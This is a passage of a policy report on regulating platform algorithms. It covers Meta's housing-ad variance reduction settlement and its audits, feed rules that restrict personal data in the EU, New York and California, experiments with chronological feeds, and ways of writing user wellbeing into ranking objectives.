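In the earlier example of a hospital and a retailer bidding against each other, the hospital's nursing ad lost the auctions for men because it was worth $0.04 there, against $0.05 for the retailer's ad. If the system multiplies the hospital's bid by 1.3 in those auctions, its ad is worth $0.052 and men begin to see it. The system could also multiply the bid by 0.8 in some auctions for women. The ad's value there would fall from $0.06 to $0.048 and it would lose, which would also narrow the gap but without showing the ad to more men.

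Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments or about what they cost.

### Targets and results

The parties set out the targets in a letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). Each target is the percentage of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three stages, in April, August and December 2023.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions. It combines the targets with figures from Guidehouse's first (2023) and fifth (2024) reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

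| Measure | Target for April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The final targets were about one to six percentage points lower for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. Results improved substantially between the two periods, especially on race, but in mid-2024 nearly a third of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 5%.

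These percentages do not show how many ads would have met the thresholds without the system, and they depend on data Meta supplied. Guidehouse received totals for each ad but no individual records. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts. To test the calculation, Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads and had Meta process them.

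In that exercise, the average racial variance across the invented ads was 5.0% without the privacy noise and 6.7% with it, so the noise made Meta's performance look worse on average. It could also make the measurement of a single ad unstable. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, Guidehouse saw results for one ad ranging from 2.9% to 26.3%. A regulator can therefore put some trust in the system-wide percentages but very little in the racial variance of one ad. The 50% cut-off for assigning race mattered less than the noise. When Guidehouse used 60% in a later test, coverage changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

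Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the government had to consent to the choice. The agreement excluded anyone who had worked for either side on the matter. The penalties for failure were mild. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the cause and describe a remedy. The parties could start a formal dispute over the targets only after Meta had missed them two periods in a row, and could go to court if the dispute process failed.

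### An outside test of the system

The 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues found that skew in delivery persisted without the correction, and also measured what the correction costs. This required running the same ad with the system on and off. Meta's rules forbid running a housing ad without its label, so the researchers used ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing. Two ads were for education, and the other four were for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product.

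Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences were lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex. The two copies of an ad went to different lists so they would not bid against each other. Six ads, two traits and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

The system reduced racial variance consistently. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. There was less gender variance to correct, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

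Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labelled ads. Those ads therefore look close to the baseline partly because of how it was estimated. But a separate check supports the estimate. Black users made up 42% of the estimated baseline and about 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts. The test also assumes that the housing label affects delivery only by switching on the VRS.

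On average, ads with the system switched on reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Both figures come from small, one-day campaigns, and the system took a few hours to start working, so the cost for a large advertiser could be quite different.

#### Job and credit ads

The settlement covered only housing, but in October 2023 Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads in the United States, and said it would soon do the same for housing and job ads in Canada (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

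The voluntary version for job and credit ads appears to be much weaker. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad to three audiences under each label. Black users received 60 to 65% of impressions without a label, 43 to 44% with the housing label, and 55 to 60% with the job or credit label. The variance under the job and credit labels stayed above the 10% allowed for most housing ads. One ad is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a company will apply a negotiated standard where nobody can enforce it. Meta had not published targets for job or credit ads, so outsiders could not tell whether it was meeting its own.

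### Three gaps in the terms

#### Counting impressions

Suppose 50 women see a housing ad once each and 10 men see it five times each. Each group accounts for 50 impressions. If the baseline is also half men and half women, the variance is zero and the ad complies, even though five times as many women as men have seen it. If the rule counted people instead of impressions, women would make up 83% of the audience and the variance would be 33%.

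Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many people in each group an ad reaches. Upturn (2025), an American non-profit, makes the same criticism. Counting impressions is still somewhat useful, since a person may need to see an ad more than once before responding. But a fifth view adds much less than the first, which gives someone the chance to apply. The limit on people reached should take priority, perhaps with a looser limit on impressions.

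#### Allowing lower access for everyone

An ad shown 600 times to women and 400 times to men has a variance of 10% against an even baseline. Meta could remove the gap by showing the ad 200 more times to men or 200 fewer times to women. Both remedies counted equally under the settlement.

This gap had visible effects in the outside test. Imana and colleagues examined six pairs of the hair-product ad, which they expected to skew towards Black women. In four pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad once the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other did not gain as much. After publication, they corrected an error in the figures for men, but their conclusions did not change.

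A regulator could also require that total impressions not fall. Someone would have to pay for the extra impressions, because a fixed budget buys fewer views when prices rise. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction prices these ads so that Meta bears part of the cost that now falls on advertisers.

#### Allowing selective application

The targets are based on the number of ads, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as an ad with a million. A platform could meet the 81% target for race by correcting small campaigns without correcting the largest 19%.

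To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analyzed about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for only about 19%. The 61% target lets a platform exempt 39% of ads, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of the impressions.

This calculation describes what the terms permitted, and there is no evidence that Meta took advantage of it. The U.S. Department of Justice said the system would operate on all housing ads. Meta's coverage was also slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the set that included smaller ones, although this does not rule out poor results among the very largest. In any case, the remedy is simple, because a regulator can set separate targets for small, medium and large campaigns. The reviewer already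 receives each ad's impression counts, so it could check those targets without new data.

### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether the higher cost was unavoidable when balancing an audience, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

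In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, and each person cost less to reach. One likely reason is that each small campaign could still target the cheapest viewers in its group. Splitting is also easier to understand, because anyone can see how much money went to each group.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure, since some groups cost more to reach. Covering both sexes and all four of Meta's racial categories would take eight campaigns, which might leave a small advertiser very little to spend on each. Advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, and US platforms do not let them target housing ads by demographic group, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Meta already divides budgets automatically for other purposes and could use the race estimates it makes for the VRS.

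Meta would then assign people to campaigns by estimated race, while its current system uses those estimates only in totals. That would be a real loss of privacy and could create new legal problems. The experiment used race from voter records, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with estimates. Imana and colleagues offer it as evidence that Meta's design is needlessly expensive, not as a finished solution.

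They also raise the possibility of letting users turn off personalised delivery for housing, job and credit ads. The ads users see would then depend less on the platform's guesses about what is relevant to them, although differences in the price of reaching each group could still skew who sees the ads.

### After court oversight

Meta's duties and the court's power to enforce them lasted only for the term of the settlement, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. The parties could have asked the court to change the agreement, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed no such request as of November 2025. Unless they made one later, Meta's obligation to run the system for housing ads ended on 27 June 2026. The settlement never required Meta to run it for job or credit ads.

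It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system for any of the three. Austin's account of it has no update after December 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. Meta may have kept the software, since it had already built it and had chosen to extend it, but it has a reason to drop it if advertisers get fewer viewers for their money.

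The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government had promised not to sue Meta under the act over the practices in its complaint, but that promise was due to expire with the settlement. A new case over later ads is therefore possible, though it would depend partly on federal policy towards disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent.

A regulator can investigate without waiting for Meta to answer, because the paired test needs only $40 a pair, a voter list and an ordinary advertiser's account. If an ad's delivery is skewed without the housing label, and adding the label no longer changes who sees it, Meta has probably switched the system off.

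## Restricting personal data in feeds

Some rules on feeds bar the use of nearly all the data a platform has about a person, including the videos they have watched and the posts they have liked. These rules are much stricter than ad rules that bar only the use of protected traits. The EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed restricted in this way as an option, while New York and California make it the default for minors. A looser rule lets each user decide which data the feed may use.

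### An optional feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's DSA applies to each of a platform's recommender systems, so changing only the main feed is not enough. The article does not list the data that platforms may use, so which data they may use depends on what counts as profiling.

Ranking posts by a user's past clicks or inferred interests is clearly profiling, while ranking them by recency or total likes is not, because neither reveals anything about the viewer. The list of accounts a user follows is harder to classify. Showing the newest posts from those accounts arguably doesn't evaluate the user, but using the list to infer that the user likes football does. *GDPR and DSA how they interact* (2025), a European Data Protection Board fact sheet, describes the non-profiling option as one that should not track people's behaviour or personal data. Taken literally, that would exclude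 even a list of followed accounts, so a drafter who wants to allow the list should say so explicitly.

While a user has the non-profiled feed switched on, the board also wants the platform to stop gathering data to profile that user for later recommendations. Otherwise, the platform could still track people who leave the profiled feed as closely as before.

### A default for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 both prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The New York law takes effect on 25 January 2027. California's became law in 2024, and a federal appeals court let most of it take effect while litigation continues, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025).

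Both laws define an addictive feed by the data it uses, not by whether it is actually addictive. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions*, a feed is addictive if it selects or orders users' posts based, even partly, on information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device, subject to a list of exceptions. The California Legislature's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* (2024) has a similar definition and list. The table compares the two laws with Article 38, for which the entries follow from the definition of profiling.

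| Data used to choose or order posts | EU option without profiling | New York, minors | California, minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past views, likes and watch time | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Interests inferred from behaviour | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Accounts followed | Probably allowed, to show their posts | Allowed, to show their posts | Allowed, to show their posts without autoplay |
| Searches | Probably allowed, to answer the search | Allowed, to answer the search | Allowed if the terms do not stay linked to the user or device |
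| Privacy and accessibility settings | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Language | Probably allowed if the user selects it | Not named, but a device setting probably qualifies | Not named, but a device setting probably qualifies |
| A post's age or total likes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York follows a football club and has watched several dieting videos. The platform may show her the club's posts, but it may not add other football clips because she follows the club, or more dieting videos because she watched the earlier ones. If she searches for diets, it may show her results, but it may not use that search to choose what appears in her feed later.

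New York's final rules, published in July 2026, limit the SAFE for Kids Act to platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds, measured over any six-month period. The barred data include a user's interactions on other platforms, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. California's law sets no percentage and covers services that offer an addictive feed as a "significant part" of what they provide. The state's attorney general proposed detailed regulations in May 2026 and was still reviewing comments as of the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

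The default will also reach some adults. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition of addictive feeds* requires a platform to use reasonable methods to determine that a user is not a minor before it provides the personalised feed without parental consent. California will have a similar requirement from January 2027. An adult who refuses an age check could therefore get the restricted feed.

California gives parents more control. Even if a parent consents to the personalised feed, the platform must limit the child to one hour of it a day unless the parent changes the setting. A parent can also require the app to open on a feed that uses no information about the child except age. That provision omits the exception for followed accounts, so a strict reading would bar the feed from using those too.

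### User control over inputs

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. If a platform has several options, users must be able to switch between them easily and at any time. But the article does not clearly require platforms to create such options.

Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, found that Meta and TikTok had taken advantage of this by late 2024. Both companies explained what influenced their recommendations, but users could do little to change them beyond filtering out keywords and hashtags, giving feedback on individual posts or turning personalisation off.

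A stronger rule would let users choose which data go into the ranking. A user might let a platform use the topics she has selected but not how long she watches each video. Reviglio and Fabbri point to a prototype by the campaign group Panoptykon that gives users this kind of choice. They think platforms have not adopted it voluntarily because it conflicts with the platforms' business incentives.

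China requires platforms to let users edit the interests the software has inferred. The video app Douyin shows these interests as tags. A user can open "food delicacies", find narrower tags such as "traditional snacks", and set how much weight each should have in recommendations.

A platform may still infer or use personal information after a user switches off raw data or removes the tag for an inferred interest. For example, a user who withholds her location may still reveal it through the local accounts she follows. Removing the food tag may not stop restaurant clips from appearing if the ranking model learns from her viewing time and does not use the tag. The rule should therefore specify whether removing an interest also stops the platform from using the behaviour that suggested it.

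In *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, Reviglio and Fabbri also propose letting users set the percentage of their feed that is personalised, or keep several profiles. They warn that too much control can tire people out, and that many users may ignore it.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

#### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known test took place around the 2020 US election. In an experiment lasting about three months, Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with Meta's researchers to move some users to a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and compare them with users who kept the ranked feed. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users.

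People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

There was no detectable change in participants' political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Cunningham (2023) calculates that any effect on affective polarization was smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

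Cunningham warns against reading this as proof that ranking has no political effect. Participants answered the survey after about six weeks on average, and the experiment changed their own feeds but not those of their friends and family. Facebook had also sharply reduced partisan content before the study began. A small effect on one person over six weeks is compatible with a much larger effect on a whole society over years. Cunningham still doubts, for other reasons, that social media caused most of the growth in US polarization.

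#### X in 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because some participants already used the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

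Turning on the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions to the right. Users who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning ranking off had no comparable effect on opinions, and engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

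A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in X's ranked and chronological feeds for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had more political posts and far fewer posts from news organisations.

| Content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Conservative posts | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Posts by political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Posts by news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
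| Posts by entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Average likes per post | 13,212 | 2,781 |

The researchers also found that users who had switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the study, these users' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so earlier ranking can continue to influence it.

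#### Why the results differ

Both studies found that users who moved from a ranked feed to a chronological one kept roughly the same political attitudes. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested the opposite switch, and they also asked about current events, on which opinions may shift more easily than party loyalty.

Removing the ranking increased political content on Facebook and Instagram but reduced it on X, because X's ranking was promoting political posts at the time. The effect of a chronological feed on content therefore depends on what the old ranking favoured and on whom people follow, so a regulator cannot assume that a result from one platform will hold on another.

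The lasting effect on which accounts people follow probably explains part of the difference between turning ranking on and off, but the evidence is not conclusive. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and more interested in news than other participants. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control.

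The effect may vary over time even on a single platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but rose in about a third of the months. The simulation counted users as followers of an account only if they had retweeted it in the previous month, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment with real feeds. Still, it suggests that a regulator should not judge a new rule on one month's data.

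### How many people choose the option

There is little public evidence on uptake, and Article 38 does not require platforms to publish uptake figures. The best available figure comes from the X experiment, in which 24% of participants said they were using the chronological feed before the study. The rest used the ranked feed, X's default.

The share of ordinary users who choose the chronological feed could well be lower. The participants were active users who had joined a survey panel, and those who chose the chronological feed used X more often than the rest. X also offered the two feeds as tabs, and probably far fewer people will use the option on a platform that hides it in a settings menu. The figure also doesn't separate those among the 76% who preferred ranking from those who had never changed the setting.

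The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines (EDPB, 2025) advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EDPB Issues First Guidelines on the Interplay Between the Digital Services Act* (2025), the board also thinks a platform should not use profiled recommendations until the user has opted in. Article 38 requires only that an option without profiling exist. An opt-in rule would change the policy considerably, because a user who ignored the question would keep the feed without profiling.

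A short rule could require platforms to offer the choice of feed on first use, keep the switch on the feed itself, and remember the user's selection. It could also require them to report each year how many users see each feed and how many switch. California already requires platforms to publish the number of minors who use their services and the number whose parents have consented to the personalised feed. Those figures will provide much better evidence on defaults, although they will measure parents' choices rather than children's.

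### Effects on the harms

#### Privacy

A feed rule protects privacy only if it restricts data collection as well as use. The New York and California definitions cover how a platform selects and orders posts, but they do not by themselves stop it from recording what a minor watches and using the record for something else. The EU board's advice to stop collecting data for profiling is stronger in this respect.

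#### Compulsive use

The experiments give some evidence that people spend less time on feeds that do not use personal data. The reduction was substantial on Meta's platforms but small and uncertain on X. Spending less time on a platform does not show that people are using it less compulsively, since they may just find the new feed dull. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing.

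The evidence is weaker still for minors, the group the state laws protect. The average participant in the X study was about 50, and a 14-year-old using a video app may react very differently. Most of what such an app shows comes from accounts the user does not follow. Removing those videos might reduce use far more than reordering posts did on X. It might also lead teenagers to follow many more accounts.

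#### Repeated exposure

Restricting the personal data that feeds can use should reduce one cause of repeated exposure to similar content. If the software cannot use a teenager's viewing history, it cannot recommend many more dieting videos because she watched one. But it can still fill her feed with dieting posts if she follows enough accounts that publish them.

A strict ban can also block safeguards against repetitive content. A platform needs a user's viewing history to detect that she has already seen ten dieting videos today, but New York and California bar it from using that history to choose posts. Even a filter that removes posts she has already seen may be unlawful if the laws are read literally. Drafters should add an exception for data that a platform uses only to reduce repetition. California could do this without a new statute, because its attorney general can create exceptions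 that help protect minors.

#### Divisive and low-quality posts

Chronological feeds have had mixed effects on the quality of what users see. Meta's chronological feed exposed users to more untrustworthy sources, which is a serious drawback if the aim is better information. But according to Cunningham, such sources made up about 3% of what Facebook users saw under normal ranking, so even a large proportional rise would leave them a small part of the feed. Uncivil content fell on Facebook, which suggests that a single change can improve the tone of a feed and worsen its sources. On X, the chronological feed had more than twice the ranked feed's share of posts from news organisations.

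#### Frequent posting

A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often. If a user follows 20 accounts, and 19 of them post once a day while the other posts 21 times, that one account supplies more than half of the day's 40 posts. The feed also favors recent posts, so a user who reads only the ten newest may miss everything her friends published that morning. Publishers and advertisers would soon learn to post often and at busy hours.

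Some people accept these drawbacks. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) found that users of Mastodon, a social network with mostly chronological feeds, generally liked chronological order because they could see what they had missed and did not feel manipulated. Some still missed having software move the most relevant posts up. These users had chosen a network known for its chronological feeds, so their preference is weak evidence of how the wider public would react to such a feed.

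### Other replacements for the personalised feed

Most of these objections apply to chronological feeds, but a ban on personal data does not require one. A platform could limit each account to three posts in a row, which would help keep frequent posters from crowding out others without using any data about the viewer. It could also let users pick topics or have editors choose some of the posts.

A platform could also rank posts by their popularity with everyone, which would be a poor result if the aim is to reduce the influence of engagement. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 posts on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Posts with more comments and more recent activity stayed in the feed longer and rose higher. The angry clip in the earlier three-post example would do well in such a feed. New York and California would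 both allow a platform to rank by total comments, because the total is not information about the viewer. A legislator who wants to stop engagement ranking needs a separate rule on engagement signals.

Changing what a feed contains can also have effects that switching to chronological order does not. In a second experiment from the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, because more of the reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

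In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking on X more precisely, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in users' feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports a sample of 1,256 US users during the 2024 election campaign. The change affected how participants felt about the opposing party, which neither of the chronological-feed experiments did.

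A platform can rank hostile posts lower based on what they say, without a profile of the viewer. The New York and California definitions would allow a platform to do this for every minor, and a feed under Article 38 could do the same. A ban on using personal data leaves the platform to decide whether to do it.

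## Setting the objective: wellbeing against revenue

Instead of restricting the data a platform uses, a law can address the purpose of its ranking. There are four main ways to do this:

- Disclosure: the platform must state what its ranking tries to maximise.
- A forbidden goal: the platform may not rank posts for certain purposes or with certain effects, such as addiction.
- A required weight: the platform must count users' wellbeing as well as its revenue.
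- A minimum: the platform may maximise revenue as long as wellbeing stays at or above a set level.

If R stands for revenue and W for wellbeing, a required weight means:

maximise R + λW

The number λ (lambda) is the amount of revenue that one unit of wellbeing is worth. A minimum means:

maximise R subject to W ≥ w

Here w is the lowest level of wellbeing that the law accepts.

### Disclosing the objective

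Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to disclose a ranking system's parameters but not its objective. Under the wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform's terms and conditions must give the criteria that are "most significant" in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. The duty extends beyond the largest platforms, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. It does not apply to search engines or require a platform to list every parameter, according to Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*.

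A platform can therefore comply while revealing little about its goal. It might explain that comments count for more than likes because they show that a post interests people. Even if that is true, users still wouldn't know how much satisfaction the company would give up for more advertising income. Article 44, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the Commission to promote standards for presenting these parameters. A standard could add an entry for the objective, but the standard would be voluntary.

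China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to publish the purposes, basic principles and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *China publishes new rules on algorithm recommendations*. But an inspector would learn almost nothing from a stated purpose such as "showing users relevant content".

AI Futures' *A (Relatively) Specific Proposal on How to Regulate Algorithmic Disclosure* suggests a stricter duty, modelled on financial reporting. Large listed companies would give a government agency the variables and the objective function for every stage of ranking, and the agency would publish them in a standard format. A company could ask for a delay if, for example, publication would help people evade a spam filter, but it would have to justify the secrecy. The proposal argues that smaller rivals who copied the formulas would get worse results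 because they have less data to train on, but it does not address copying by large rivals.

A standard format needs a common list of objectives, and Franck and Peitz's list could be used. Besides independent advice, it has fifteen objectives, which they sort into three groups.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate income | Earning from other sellers' transactions; selling the platform's own products; extracting more value from users; paid recommendations; creating space for ads; learning users' preferences |
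| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping how users perceive options; steering demand to suit operations; making users or businesses depend on the company's wider services; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

The list also shows that R in the two formulas is a simplification. Extra ads bring in money today but may drive away users who would have brought in more later. A regulator who asks for "the objective" may receive whichever of the sixteen sounds best, so it would be better to ask which objectives each model serves and how the company decides between them when they conflict.

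Disclosure also works only if someone uses the information. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency provisions will depend heavily on the bodies that oversee them.

### Forbidding a goal

Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithm Recommendations for Internet Information Services* (2022) prohibits "algorithm models that induce user addiction" or excessive consumption. It also requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

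Article 8 covers models that "induce" addiction, whatever their designers intended. A ban that covered only intentional addiction would achieve little, because a company can reward expected viewing time without aiming for addiction, and compulsive use may follow. Under Article 8, though, the regulator has to define addiction, measure it and show that the ranking model caused it, rather than notifications or autoplay. The article also sets no threshold, so a company can't tell in advance how much compulsive use would violate it.

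Forbidding a goal is easier when there is something to compare the ranking with. Franck and Peitz discuss an example from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest platforms connecting businesses with users from favouring their own products over those of rivals. An inspector can compare two similar products and ask why the platform's own ranks higher. This is still difficult, because users and businesses often cannot observe whether relevance, payment or self-interest explains a product's position. For addiction, the closest equivalent is an experiment that gives similar users different feeds.

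### Giving wellbeing a weight

In the three-post example, let each post's engagement score stand for revenue. Suppose a second model predicts the chance that the user would say the post was "worth my time" if asked, and let that chance stand for wellbeing.

| Post | R | W | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| B, an angry political clip | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
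| C, a recipe | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

At λ = 1, B still ranks first, although it is the post the user is least likely to value. C overtakes B when λ rises above 1.04, and B falls to last when λ rises above 1.6. A duty that only requires platforms to include wellbeing can therefore leave the top of the feed unchanged, because a platform with λ = 1 could truthfully tell an inspector that wellbeing counts in every score.

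Writing λ = 2 into the law would not be enough either, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of R. If the platform multiplies all its engagement weights by ten, the posts keep the same order by engagement, but R becomes 2.0, 6.8 and 1.6. With λ = 2, the scores are then 3.2, 7.4 and 3.2, and B ranks first again. The law would have to fix the scale of both quantities or let the regulator adjust λ whenever the platform changes its weights.

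The company could also choose a definition of W that suits it. Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change, which favoured comments, as good for users' wellbeing. If W were the chance of a comment, B would gain the most from a rule meant to protect users.

### Setting a minimum

If the law sets a minimum level of wellbeing, the legislator does not have to decide how much revenue wellbeing is worth. Suppose the platform can show two of the three posts and must keep their average W at or above w.

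| Posts shown | Total R | Average W |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Without a rule, the platform shows A and B. A minimum of 0.5 makes it switch to B and C, which costs about 5% of its revenue. A minimum of 0.6 forces it to show A and C, which costs 59%. No pair meets a minimum of 0.75. A regulator who picks a number without knowing the options could therefore impose a trivial burden or an impossible one. In the Meta housing settlement, the two sides dealt with a similar problem by having the company share months of test results before they agreed on targets.

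The platform can still show the angry clip under a minimum average of 0.5 because the recipe's score raises the average. If the law applied the same minimum to each post, the platform would have to drop B. Averages across users can hide harm in the same way. If 90% of users have a score of 0.6 and the other 10% have 0.2, the average is 0.56 and the platform passes. A separate minimum for teenagers or for the heaviest users would catch low scores in those groups.

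A minimum also holds when a harmful post becomes more profitable. If B's engagement score rose to 3.0, it would score 3.6 at λ = 2 and return to the top, but a minimum average of 0.6 would still exclude it. But a company gains nothing under a minimum by improving wellbeing beyond w, whereas a weight rewards every improvement.

How much revenue the company loses depends on what else it can show. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, modelled a platform that maximises any reward it likes, such as clicks or time, while meeting a rule that its feed must treat certain pairs of users similarly. They found conditions under which the rule reduces the platform's reward only slightly, and varied content was key to this result. Their rule did not concern wellbeing, but variety matters in a similar way in the three-post example, where the minimum of 0.5 loses the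 company little revenue only because it can show a recipe that earns almost as much as the holiday photo.

### Why viewing time is a poor guide to wellbeing

Both formulas need a figure for W, but platforms know much more about what people do than about how they feel. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can go wrong by assuming that people who keep watching are enjoying themselves.

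They compare the platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest wants more or wishes the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value v from each item it still wants to see, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants to continue. With probability p, an item also appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Every item takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth c. This gives:

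expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the user = (v − c)/(1 − q) − pc/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the user wanted, and the part with p covers the extra items viewed on impulse, which take time but give the user no benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table uses v = 3 and c = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
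|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can double viewing from 5 to 10 items by making its content either more interesting or harder to stop watching. The first change doubles the user's benefit and the second halves it, but the session lengths are identical. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop watching, viewing rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the value that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

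Engagement can be a poor measure of wellbeing even when nobody acts on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold a viewer's interest when one short video would have been enough. But maximising engagement works fairly well if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it has similar value. A law that treated every increase in viewing as a harm would penalise a platform for making better videos.

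The model is theoretical and does not estimate how much viewing on any real platform is impulsive. It also assumes that each item affects the user independently, so it can't represent how watching forty dieting videos might cause harm that watching one would not. Its main lesson for a legislator is that a platform must not calculate W from engagement alone, because R + λW would then reward engagement twice.

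### Measuring wellbeing directly

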